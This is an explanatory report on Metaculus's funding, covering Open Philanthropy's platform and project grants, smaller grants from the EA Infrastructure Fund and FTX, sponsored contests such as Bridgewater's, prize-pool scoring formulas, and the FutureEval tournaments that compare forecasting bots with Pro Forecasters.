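# How Metaculus is funded: Open Philanthropy grants, other donors and sponsored tournaments

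## What Metaculus is and why it needs outside money

Metaculus is a website where members of the public estimate the chances of future events, run by a company of the same name. Its questions cover science, technology, health, geopolitics and artificial intelligence (AI), and news articles often cite its forecasts of when AI will match people in all areas. The site is free to use and forecasters bet no money, so the company needs outside funding. Most of the funding on public record came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

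The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded Metaculus in 2015, though Metaculus's FAQ credits only Aguirre and Laughlin, and Metaculus elsewhere dates the site's debut to 2016. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI and other powerful technologies. Metaculus is based in Santa Cruz, California, and had 25 employees in 2023. Built In's *Metaculus*, an undated profile on a jobs site, lists 32.

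### How a forecast becomes a score

A user opens a question, such as whether the US and China will go to war before 2035, and moves a slider to the probability they think is right. For questions about a quantity or a date, users spread probabilities over a range. They can revise or withdraw a forecast until the question closes. Metaculus calculates the Community Prediction as the median of the current forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. The median is the middle value, so a single user who enters 1% or 99% barely moves it. By default, Metaculus leaves bots out of the calculation.

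Metaculus works through a small example with three invented forecasters and a question that stays open for five days. Alex enters 80% and keeps to it. Bailey enters 60% and withdraws at the end of the third day. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. The Community Prediction begins at 70%, halfway between Alex and Bailey, drops to 60% when Cedar arrives and ends at 50% once Bailey has gone. (A simple average would have dropped to 53% on the second day, because Cedar's low number would have pulled harder.)

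Nobody can judge these forecasts until the outcome is known. Metaculus then "resolves" the question and scores them. If the answer is Yes, Alex ends with a Peer score of +96, Bailey with +10 and Cedar with −106. The Peer score compares each forecaster with the others, and the three totals sum to zero. Metaculus aims to keep its scoring "proper", meaning that people do best, on average, by entering the probability they really believe.

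It is hard to judge a forecaster's skill from one question, since an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five. Over many questions, luck averages out. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Metaculus reports a score of 0.108 for its Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. That is well below 0.25, though a Brier score also depends on how hard the questions were.

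None of this works unless each question has a definite answer, and that takes labour. Metaculus staff write many of the questions. Any user can propose one, but moderators pick the best submissions and edit them. Only the company's administrators can resolve a question, which means checking the outcome against the exact wording. If reports conflict, they resolve it as "Ambiguous", and if the wording didn't foresee what happened, they annul it. In both cases nobody gets a score. Metaculus counts more than 11,000 resolved questions, all of which needed this preparation and checking.

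### Free to use, but not to run

On Kalshi and Polymarket, the best-known prediction markets, users buy and sell shares that pay out if an event occurs, and the price of a share serves as the forecast. The operator can take a fee on trades. As Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains, forecasters on Metaculus buy no shares and stake no money, so there is no trade to take a fee from. Money instead goes from prize pools to the forecasters. Metaculus could charge readers, but a paywall would conflict with its stated aim of informing the public and would probably drive away some of the volunteers whose forecasts are its product.

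Metaculus spends most of its money on people. *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*, a letter from then chief executive Gaia Dempsey, reports that staff rewrote nearly the whole application that year and that the company doubled its headcount. Two years later, Sylvain Chevalier announced another full rewrite in *Predictions as Public Works Project*, which he attributed to the code's age and the wish to make it open source. Metaculus also pays Pro Forecasters, people with strong records who work on selected questions and write out their reasoning.

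Prizes are Metaculus's most visible expense but probably one of its smaller ones. Dempsey counts 13 new tournaments in 2022, with $77,500 in prize money between them. Metaculus has not published a payroll figure. If each of its 25 employees in 2023 cost $120,000 in pay, taxes and benefits, which is likely low for a Californian software company, payroll would be $3 million a year, nearly forty times the 2022 prizes. Even if this rough estimate is off by a good deal, a funder who pays only for prizes leaves the main cost uncovered.

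### The public benefit charter

In September 2022 Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to stated public purposes. Such a company can still have stockholders and make money for them. Delaware law, for example, requires its managers to balance the stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit in the charter and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Metaculus did not name its state of incorporation when it announced the change.

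Metaculus wrote three commitments into its charter:

- to foster the growth and learning of the forecasting and forecasting research communities
- to support organisations that serve the public good by informing their decisions
- to increase public access to forecasts of public interest

In the announcement, the team also promised to report on these commitments every year. In autumn 2026 Metaculus still had the words "Public Benefit Corporation" on its site.

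The nearest thing to such a report is the 2022 year-in-review letter, which Metaculus posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It covers relevant work, including tournaments, research papers, essays and new features. Dempsey mentions a $5.5 million grant from Open Philanthropy and the prize total, but gives no figures for revenue, spending or cash in hand. No similar letter for a later year appears to be public, although the company may have reported privately to its stockholders. In any case, Metaculus promised to report on three public benefits, which it could do every year without publishing any accounts.

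### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Cari Tuna, a former journalist, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, fund most Open Philanthropy grants through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no full-time staff. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Open Philanthropy's staff investigate possible grants and Good Ventures usually pays, which is why Open Philanthropy's grant pages use the phrase "recommended a grant".

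Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 to signal that it now works for other donors as well as Tuna and Moskovitz. By then it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors supplied over $100 million of the total of more than $650 million in 2024, so Good Ventures remained by far the largest source.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritises preventing catastrophes, including any that AI might cause. Past data are a poor guide to events that have never happened, so people who must choose between such risks need another way to estimate their probability. This largely explains the interest in forecasting. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also use forecasting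 in their own work, often writing down probabilities for how a grant will turn out and checking them later. The organisation ran a grant programme for forecasting until 30 March 2026, and says it still makes key forecasting grants through its other funds.

### Five forms of support

Organisations can fund Metaculus in very different ways. The most flexible is a platform grant, which pays for the website, staff and services in general. Open Philanthropy made one "to support work to improve its online forecasting platform", a purpose broad enough to cover an engineer's salary or a redesign.

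A project grant or contract pays for one defined piece of work. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* records $532,400 for contests between people and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Contract money can also reach Metaculus through another organization. Open Philanthropy agreed to pay Hypermind, another forecasting company, $121,124 to run a tournament on AI progress with Metaculus, according to the funder's text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*. It is unclear how much of that sum, if any, Metaculus received.

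In a sponsored contest, an outside organisation puts up prize money for the most accurate forecasters. Metaculus's 2025 contest for the hedge fund Bridgewater had a prize pool of $25,000. Prize money goes to the winners and doesn't help pay Metaculus's staff. Any fee the sponsor pays Metaculus to write the questions and run the contest is income from services, like the fees for setting up private copies of the platform or hiring out Pro Forecasters.

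Gifts in kind are harder to identify or value. Improve the News, a news aggregator developed by MIT researchers, supports the software that Metaculus uses to match news articles to questions. This looks more like an exchange than a gift, because Dempsey describes a collaboration in which Metaculus forecasts appeared in more than 800 of the aggregator's articles. Metaculus compares its forecasters to Wikipedia editors, and their unpaid work is surely the largest gift in kind, though no accounts put a value on it.

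### Why the record comes from funders

If Metaculus were a US charity, much of this would be easy to look up. A charity of its size has to file a yearly return, Form 990, with the tax authorities and show it to anyone who asks. The form gives total revenue, spending by broad category, assets, and the pay of senior staff. It separates donations from income earned by selling services, which is the split one would most like to see for Metaculus. (Even so, most charities can keep their donors' names out of the public copy.)

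A private company has no such duty. Unless it sells securities to the public, US law does not generally require it to publish an income statement or balance sheet, or to say who owns it. Public benefit status adds a duty to report on the benefit. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, by the law firm Akin Gump, says that such companies must typically publish a yearly report on how well they are meeting their social goals, but that Delaware departs from this model. The Delaware Code requires a statement to stockholders at least every two years. A company's charter or bylaws can require the statement more often or make it public, according to FindLaw's *Periodic statements and third-party certification*. Under either model, the company reports on the public good it does and can keep its finances private.

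Open Philanthropy published a page for many of its grants, giving the recipient, the amount, the date and a sentence or two on the purpose. These pages are good evidence that it approved a given sum. They are weaker evidence of the total it paid, because it typically published nothing about contractor agreements, though it made an exception for Hypermind. The record has also become harder to use since Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that each fund now shows a selection of featured grants, which replaces the central database, and concedes that the "radical transparency" of the early years "didn't scale well". Coefficient Giving has only promised to keep the page of its closed forecasting programme online until the end of 2026.

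Sponsors and clients publish even less. A hedge fund has no reason to announce what it pays for a forecasting contest, and Metaculus does not list its fees. The known grants therefore add up to a minimum for what Open Philanthropy provided, but outsiders can't calculate its share of Metaculus's income because the total isn't public.

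## Grants that pay for the platform

Open Philanthropy approved three platform grants to Metaculus, totaling $11.25 million: $5.5 million in May 2022, $3 million in April 2023 and $2.75 million in April 2024. Every other grant to Metaculus on public record is far smaller than any of these. Metaculus rewrote its software twice in those years, so the grants probably made much of the current site possible.

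### What Open Philanthropy hoped to get

The 2022 grant was for improving Metaculus's "forecasting platform and service offerings". According to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022), Open Philanthropy expected the grant to help it, its grantees and "many others" plan better for things such as "extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens" (germs built or altered in a laboratory). Dempsey announced the grant that July in *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good* (2022). Both descriptions can be true, but Open Philanthropy was paying for a tool it meant to use, while Metaculus presented the money as support for a public service.

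Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* (2023) is more specific than the earlier wording about the product, but vaguer about who would use it. It no longer mentions the planning tools or the grantees. Open Philanthropy now expected "more accurate and calibrated forecasts" on subjects relevant to its work, which would help people and organisations in those fields make better decisions. Forecasts are calibrated if their probabilities match how often things happen, so events given a 70% chance occur about 70% of the time. The subjects it named were AI and "biosecurity and pandemic preparedness", which is the name of one of its own grant programmes. This made the biological subject somewhat broader, since most pandemics don't start in a laboratory.

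Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) repeats this reasoning almost word for word and adds one sentence, which says that Metaculus has a strong track record and that organisations can hire it to make forecasts or run tournaments. Better services were one of the aims of the 2022 grant, and by 2024 Open Philanthropy was citing the services as a reason to give.

Open Philanthropy never named a decision of its own that it expected these forecasts to change. It also didn't publish a target, such as a level of accuracy or a number of questions about pandemics, though it may have agreed one with Metaculus privately. A platform grant is hard to confine to two subjects, because an engineer who makes the site faster helps people forecasting an election as much as people forecasting bird flu. Open Philanthropy gave the money because of its interest in AI and biosecurity,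 but outsiders can learn little from that about how Metaculus spent it.

It is also unclear how long each grant was supposed to last. The spring dates suggest yearly funding. If so, Metaculus had $5.5 million for the first eleven months and $3 million for the next twelve, a drop of 45%. A larger sum would make sense in the first year, when the company doubled its headcount. But Metaculus could equally have spread the first grant over several years and used the later ones as top-ups, in which case there was no sudden drop.

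### All recorded awards

As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy's grants database listed five awards to Metaculus. Two of them funded projects rather than the platform: a small contract for work on forecasting machine learning and a grant for contests between people and language models.

| Award | Date | Amount | Kind | Programme in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forecasting Tournament | July 2019 (inferred) | $100,000 | Project contract | Forecasting |
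| Platform Development | May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Platform grant | Forecasting |
| Platform Development (2023) | April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Platform grant | Forecasting |
| Platform Development (2024) | April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Platform grant | Forecasting |
| Forecasting Tournaments | About 2024 (inferred) | $532,400 | Project grant | Potential Risks from Advanced AI |
| **Total** | | **$11,882,400** | | |

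Two of the dates are inferences. Good Ventures mentions earlier support in July 2019, and the $100,000 contract is the only award on the list that fits. The contests between people and language models began in 2024, so Open Philanthropy probably approved the $532,400 around then. The total leaves out the Hypermind contract because it went to another company.

Adding up the awards by the programme in the last column can be misleading. The four under "Forecasting" total $11.35 million, but that excludes funding for the contests with language models. The labels have also changed. Open Philanthropy originally described the $100,000 contract as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, and it had no forecasting programme in 2019. It presumably moved the older awards to "Forecasting" after creating that programme.

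The list contains no award from 2025, and none from 2026 appears to be public. But Coefficient Giving now shows only selected grants, so it could have made one to Metaculus without listing it. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Metaculus "continues to receive millions of dollars per year". That was roughly true from 2022 to 2024, but the post gives no source showing that it still is, and no later platform grant is on record.

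### Smaller grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund and FTX

Metaculus had money for staff before the first platform grant. Some of it came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which uses donations to fund projects that support the effective altruism movement. *May-August 2021*, the fund's grant report for that period (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021), lists two grants to Metaculus. The first, of $234,543, was mainly for salaries for staff to run about ten tournaments on topics such as biosecurity, animal welfare and global poverty, build tools for forecasters and decision-makers, and survey the platform's impact every year. About two months later the fund added $73,500, of which $20,000 was for prizes and the rest for a year's salary for someone to write questions relevant to effective altruism. The two grants total $308,043, or 18% of what the fund gave to all 38 recipients in the report.

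Daniel and colleagues also provide the nearest thing to a public figure for what Metaculus's staff cost. The grants were for six people whose hours added up to 3.15 full-time jobs. Without the prize money, and assuming the rest covered one year, that is about $91,000 per full-time job. At this rate the 25 employees of 2023 would have cost $2.3 million a year, against the earlier rough estimate of $3 million. The platform grants of 2023 and 2024 were therefore each about as large as a year's payroll. (The fund may have paid only part of some salaries, in which case the true cost was higher.)

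One of the fund's managers, Michael Aird, was working with Metaculus on a tournament when Metaculus applied to the fund. He gathered information and gave his colleagues his thoughts, but did not vote. The fund got some of its own money from Open Philanthropy, which had just awarded it $500,000. The managers tentatively decided that they would normally turn down Open Philanthropy grantees who planned to ask Open Philanthropy for more, so that the two funders would not pay for the same thing. Metaculus received its $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy six months after the report's payout date. Under the managers' rule, that grant would have made it harder for Metaculus to keep getting money from the fund. Daniel and colleagues also mention two smaller grants from the Long-Term Future Fund but do not give the amounts.

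The FTX Future Fund was a grantmaker financed by the people behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In October 2022 Metaculus used a grant from it to launch the Forecasting Our World in Data tournament. Our World in Data is a website that publishes statistics on global problems and progress, and the tournament covered thirty of its measures, including carbon dioxide emissions, supercomputer performance and nuclear stockpiles. Forecasters predicted each measure 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. Metaculus rewarded accuracy for the two shortest periods and good written analysis for the others, because those forecasts would take at least ten years to check. It also had Pro Forecasters predict the same measures alongside the public.

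The prize pool was $20,000. Metaculus did not publish the size of the grant, but it said the grant made the project possible. The money therefore probably also went towards staff and Pro Forecasters, and came to much more than $20,000.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, about a month after the launch. After a bankruptcy, those managing a company's remaining assets can try to recover ("claw back") payments it made shortly before it failed. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the tournament still had its funding, and whether Metaculus could pay the winners even if it had to give the money back. Metaculus replied that it would make sure they got their prizes. It didn't say whether the whole grant had arrived or whether it expected to return any, and it's unclear what happened to the money later. Metaculus had to stand by its promise long after FTX failed, since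 nobody could score the three-year forecasts until autumn 2025. Still, $20,000 was a manageable risk for a company that had received $5.5 million in spring 2022.

### The Forecasting Fund opens and closes

Open Philanthropy had no forecasting programme when it made its first two platform grants. Its AI governance team, led by Luke Muehlhauser, handled forecasting grants at the time, which helps explain why AI is so prominent in the reasons for them. Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* on 19 February 2024 that forecasting had become an official focus area with two full-time staff, himself and Javier Prieto. They wanted more decision-makers to use forecasts, and accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly change a decision. Tereick said they were not yet sure which kinds of project were most promising. He also promised to keep supporting the forecasting community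 in general, and the third platform grant, made two months later, fits that promise.

Metaculus was already one of the programme's largest recipients. Mo Putera, commenting on the forum version of Tereick's announcement, *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024), picked out the biggest forecasting grants up to then. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security at the University of Maryland had received just under $8 million over two years to develop two forecasting platforms for policymakers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts better and more useful, had received $6.3 million over three years. Metaculus's platform grants overtook both. Other commenters doubted that forecasting was a good use of charitable money.

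In its last call for proposals, the programme sought AI forecasting systems rather than websites where people make forecasts. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, open until early February 2026, also invited tools and research that would help AI models support sound reasoning. Coefficient Giving planned to spend around $8 million to $10 million. It expected AI to match or beat the best human forecasters soon, which would make forecasts much cheaper and quicker to produce.

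Metaculus could have proposed a project, but the terms didn't suit it. Coefficient Giving preferred nonprofits and held for-profit companies, such as Metaculus, to a higher standard. It expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. Even $1 million is little more than a third of the 2024 platform grant. Anyone proposing a new test of AI forecasting accuracy had to show that it would improve on existing ones, and the call named Metaculus's among them.

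Applications to the programme closed on 7 February. On 25 February Coefficient Giving posted a notice that it was winding down the programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer of them than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March 2026, just over two years after Tereick's announcement.

Coefficient Giving gave no reason in the February notice or on the fund's page. A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which Alexander Berger published on 12 March, reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025, an increase of over 50%, and that nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026. Spending on technical AI safety had risen from $46 million to $157 million. Berger also writes that an extra dollar should do about as much good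 in one fund as in any other, and that if it doesn't, money should move to where it does more. He describes grantmakers' time as scarce, too. Either consideration could lead a growing organisation to close a small programme, but Berger offers them as general principles, and linking them to the Forecasting Fund is guesswork.

Others in the field have said a little more about the effects of the closure than about its cause. Nuño Sempere, who writes a forecasting newsletter, discussed it in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026). His account is paywalled, but in the free part he mentions that a grant related to the newsletter will not be renewed. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, the founder of QURI, a small group that makes software for estimating uncertain quantities, recalls that the FTX Future Fund and then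 the Forecasting Fund took an interest in this kind of work, and that "both closed fairly quickly". Metaculus had received money from both funders.

Coefficient Giving may still support Metaculus after the closure. It lists Navigating Transformative AI, its fund for work on advanced AI, among those that still make key forecasting grants. Forecasts of AI progress and contests between people and AI systems would fit easily within that fund. A grant for the whole site would be harder to justify, because it would compete with AI safety research for money while also paying for questions about elections and epidemics. But this would be close to the arrangement before 2024, when the AI governance team handled forecasting and Metaculus received the $5.5 million and $3 million grants.

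Metaculus appears to have said nothing publicly about its finances since the fund closed, but it was still running contests in autumn 2026. It opened that season's Metaculus Cup on 28 August with $5,000 in prizes, and offered another $2,500 if the Community Prediction beat a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. Prizes this small are poor evidence of whether a company can pay its staff, but the contest shows that Metaculus was still operating about two and a half years after the last recorded platform grant. Over that period, 25 employees would cost between $5.7 million and $7.5 million at the two rates of pay used earlier, at least twice the $2.75 million Open Philanthropy gave in 2024. Unless Metaculus has cut its staff sharply, it must have drawn on savings, unpublished grants or income from paying clients.

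## Sponsored tournaments and paid forecasting work

Paying clients may have helped keep Metaculus going since its last recorded platform grant, but there is no public figure for how much they pay. Metaculus sells tournaments, work by its Pro Forecasters and private copies of its platform, but doesn't publish its prices. Most of the published figures are prize pools, which go to forecasters rather than to Metaculus.

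### What a sponsor gets

A sponsor first tells Metaculus what problem it wants to solve, and Metaculus draws up a proposal. Staff then break the problem down into questions with definite answers. For example, a hedge fund that wants to know whether the AI boom will last might ask how much capital spending Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon will report for one quarter, a question Bridgewater used to advertise its 2026 contest. Anyone with a free account can usually enter the tournament. The sponsor receives a summary of the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and some clients also get regular reports.

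Under its general competition rules, Metaculus (2025) alone decides how each question resolves, so the sponsor has no formal say in the results. The sponsor's employees and their households can't enter. Metaculus may pass its rights in entries to the sponsor. Bots can't normally win prizes, but people may use AI tools as long as the final forecast is their own.

The largest prize pools are $50,000. In early 2025, the pool was $2,500 for forecasters who answered questions from Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor US democracy. Metaculus hasn't said, for any particular tournament, whether the sponsor also pays a fee or whether grants cover the staff's work.

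### How Metaculus divides a prize pool

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* has the current formula, which dates from March 2024. Metaculus adds up each forecaster's Peer scores across the tournament, counting 0 for any question they skipped. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. The others share the pool in proportion to the squares of their totals:

prize = pool × (own total)² ÷ (sum of everyone's squared positive totals)

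Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* works through an example with five forecasters, 30 questions and a $1,000 prize pool. With a $5,000 pool, the size of the autumn 2026 Metaculus Cup's, the prizes would be as follows.

| Forecaster | Total Peer score | Total squared | Share | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, there from the start | 1,200 | 1,440,000 | 76.2% | $3,810 |
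| Equally good, joins halfway | 600 | 360,000 | 19.0% | $952 |
| Good, there from the start | 300 | 90,000 | 4.8% | $238 |
| Bad | −600 | not counted | 0% | $0 |
| Very bad | −1,500 | not counted | 0% | $0 |

The second forecaster is as skilled as the first but wins only a quarter as much, because their total score is half as large and prizes are proportional to its square. This suits sponsors, who want early forecasts on all their questions. The previous formula penalized latecomers less, but one person sometimes won over 90% of the pool, which discouraged others from taking part.

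Most people who enter a big tournament win nothing. Metaculus no longer pays prizes below $50 and gives that money to higher scorers, so a forecaster must earn at least 1% of a $5,000 pool to be paid. It also hides the Community Prediction for the first part of many tournament questions, because forecasters could otherwise do fairly well by copying it and the sponsor would pay for the same forecast many times.

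### Open Philanthropy's first AI tournament

Open Philanthropy was buying forecasts from Metaculus well before it made its first platform grant. Carl Shulman, an outside adviser, recommended the $100,000 contract for forecasts about machine learning. Open Philanthropy barred such advisers from recommending money for organisations they were affiliated with, and its own decision-makers discussed each recommendation.

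The contract probably paid for Forecasting AI Progress, a public tournament that opened in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes. Prieto (2023) says in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasts in 2019, which fits the contract's likely date of July that year. If the contract did pay for the tournament, half the money went to prizes. The contract may also have covered a smaller set of AI questions that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020 for top forecasters and AI safety experts.

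Hypermind ran the same questions on its own site. Good Ventures dates Hypermind's $121,124 contract to collaborate on the tournament to March 2021, about twenty months after the Metaculus contract. Luke Muehlhauser, not Shulman, handled it for Open Philanthropy. Hypermind received a second contract that month, for $147,180, which Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* describes only as support for forecasts on AI development. The two contracts total $268,304, more than two and a half times what Metaculus got.

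Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* describes three rounds of about 30 questions each, with horizons of roughly six months, one year and two years. Forecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do), the power of the fastest supercomputers, the number of new papers in parts of machine learning and the market value of technology companies. Metaculus paid only the top five in each round and the top five overall, and people had to forecast every question in a round to qualify. The overall first prize was $7,500, and another $6,500 went to essays on the long-term future of AI.

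When Open Philanthropy announced its forecasting programme in 2024, one commenter complained that a Metaculus tournament on AI had attracted few forecasters, had been no fun and had probably improved almost no important decisions. The commenter didn't name the tournament, but this one fits best because it was about AI, had a large prize pool and drew only 25 to 100 people per question.

The forecasts weren't very good either. Prieto, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was giving his own views, looked at the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Metaculus's combined forecast only narrowly beat chance. It averaged 0.70 on a measure that gives 0 to a forecast spread evenly over the whole range, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type. The forecasts were too low for progress on benchmarks and too high for computing power and numbers of papers.

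Low turnout probably wasn't the cause, since Prieto found that forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters. The questions may have been harder than usual. He also doubted whether some of them were worth asking. The list of the fastest supercomputers, for instance, mostly contains machines that run scientific simulations and don't train AI, so Open Philanthropy would have learned little about AI progress from even a perfect forecast of their speed.

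### Language models against people

Open Philanthropy's later grant of $532,400 came from a call for projects that test language models on "consequential real-world tasks". Open Philanthropy didn't say which tournaments the grant was for, but it almost certainly paid for the AI Forecasting Benchmark, which began in the third quarter of 2024 and which Metaculus now calls FutureEval. Metaculus planned four quarterly tournaments with $30,000 in prizes each. The $120,000 total would have used 23% of the grant and left $412,400 for staff, Pro Forecasters and computing.

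Only bots can enter these tournaments. Each bot is a program that reads a question, usually searches for news, gets a probability from one or more language models and submits the answer without human help. AI companies charge for each use of their models, so running a bot on hundreds of questions costs money. In July 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic donated prepaid credits for using their models to the people building bots.

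In the spring 2026 tournament, for example, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It used the remaining questions to pick the ten best bots. Picking them on the shared questions would have favored bots that happened to be lucky on those questions. Metaculus then combined the ten bots' forecasts into one team forecast, did the same for the Pros and compared the two.

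The result is a head-to-head score. Zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative number means the Pros did better. If the score follows the usual Peer formula with only two entrants, then for a yes-or-no question it is

100 × (ln b − ln p)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 then means that where the Pros gave the true outcome 60%, the bots gave it about 49%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%.

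| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement over the first year, and the margins of error were wide. Metaculus put the plausible range for the first score at −21.8 to −0.7. The gap then almost closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

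*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest score. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The Pros may be slightly better or slightly worse than the bots, and finding out would take far more questions. Individual Pros did better than the team scores suggest. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

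The weaker bots are still well behind. Wilson found that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. A good language model no longer seems to be enough. Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots, which give different models the same simple prompt. One of them won in the first quarter of 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of search in parallel and combined repeated forecasts, although Metaculus doesn't claim that this is why it won.

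Metaculus also uses these in-house bots to rank the models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which donated credits, made the four best models in the spring ranking, followed by models from DeepSeek and xAI, though the margins of error overlap a lot. The shared prompt gave the donors no obvious advantage in this ranking, though free credits probably encouraged outside developers to build their bots on the donors' models.

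### Who pays for FutureEval now

Metaculus doesn't appear to have said who pays for FutureEval's prizes and staff. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) puts the prizes at $175,000 a year, which is about the total for three seasonal tournaments of $50,000 and a $1,000 contest every two weeks. Open Philanthropy's grant may still be covering some of the cost. The $412,400 left after the first four tournaments would cover more than two years of prizes, but only if none of it went to staff or the Pros.

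Metaculus (2026) names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as donors of credits, and AskNews, a news search company, provides free searches. Metaculus hasn't put a value on the credits or the searches. OpenAI's credits had been running out faster than the others, and before the summer tournament Metaculus expected to ask developers to use fewer of them.

### Bridgewater's contests

Bridgewater uses its contests to find staff. Metaculus' *Bridgewater Forecasting Contest 2024* had 50 questions, a $25,000 prize pool and separate rankings for undergraduates and for everyone. A forecaster with the username Mvem won both. Bridgewater then reviewed the results alongside entrants' résumés.

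The 2025 contest had the same prize pool, but over 17,000 people from more than 100 countries registered, more than ten times as many as the year before (Metaculus, 2025). Only 3,348 took part, but they made 161,020 predictions on 46 questions, so the prize money came to about 16 cents per prediction. The pool rose to $30,000 for the 2026 contest, which ran from 12 January to 13 March. According to Metaculus, several top forecasters had received offers after the 2025 contest.

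Forecasting AI Progress had twice as much prize money as Bridgewater's 2025 contest but attracted far fewer people. The chance of a job at a well-known hedge fund probably explains much of the difference, though Metaculus had also grown in the meantime. Bridgewater also has less reason to care about the forecasts than Open Philanthropy, which got nothing else for its money. Bridgewater's contest succeeds if it finds two or three good analysts, even if nobody at the firm ever looks at the predictions.

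### Pro Forecasters, private instances and AI testing

A client who needs the forecasts themselves can hire Pro Forecasters. Metaculus helps choose the questions and picks the team. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, has used Pros to forecast flu and other respiratory diseases. During the season, the Pros updated their forecasts as threats such as bird flu and measles emerged, and Metaculus sent the agency monthly reports. The public forecast on the same subjects in an open tournament, an arrangement Metaculus had already tried in the project FTX funded.

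Eight Pros worked on the 2024–25 season. The CDC's official outlook for that season included combined probability estimates for the first time, which is better evidence of practical use than exists for most Metaculus projects. Metaculus calls the work a collaboration and gives no contract value, so it is unclear how much the CDC paid, if anything.

Organisations that want to forecast in private can have their own copy of the platform, where employees might predict whether a product will ship on time or a rival will cut its prices. Metaculus charges a monthly or yearly fee and either hosts the copy itself or installs it on the client's computers. A few long-standing clients would give the company steadier income than one-off tournaments. But Metaculus made its code open source in 2024, and by February 2025 a dozen organisations had made their own copies of it. A client with capable engineers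 may not need to pay Metaculus for anything but hosting and support.

The newest services grew out of the AI tournaments. Metaculus' *Work With Us* offers custom tests of language models and forecasting bots, public or private bot tournaments, and joint research. AI companies, including those whose models Metaculus already ranks, are obvious potential customers, but Metaculus doesn't name any clients for these services.

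## Independence, dependence and value for money

There is no public evidence that a funder has ever changed a Metaculus forecast or influenced how a question resolved. Critics who argued at length against forecasting grants in 2024 and 2026 complained about waste and did not raise such a case, as they surely would have if they had known of one. Funders can still affect what Metaculus publishes less directly, mainly by influencing which questions it asks and who answers them.

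### How a funder could affect the forecasts

Questions are the easiest thing for a funder to buy, and sponsors do so openly. The EA Infrastructure Fund paid a year's salary for someone to write questions relevant to effective altruism. Metaculus also lists effective altruism as one of its six main subjects, along with science, technology, AI, health and geopolitics, and gives other subjects lower priority. This doesn't make any particular forecast wrong, but a question's wording can change the answer a lot. For example, a question about when AI will pass certain tests may get a much earlier answer than one about when it will do most people's jobs.

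Metaculus appoints the moderators who choose among users' proposed questions, according to its FAQ. Under an older version of its community guidelines, users elected some of the moderators.

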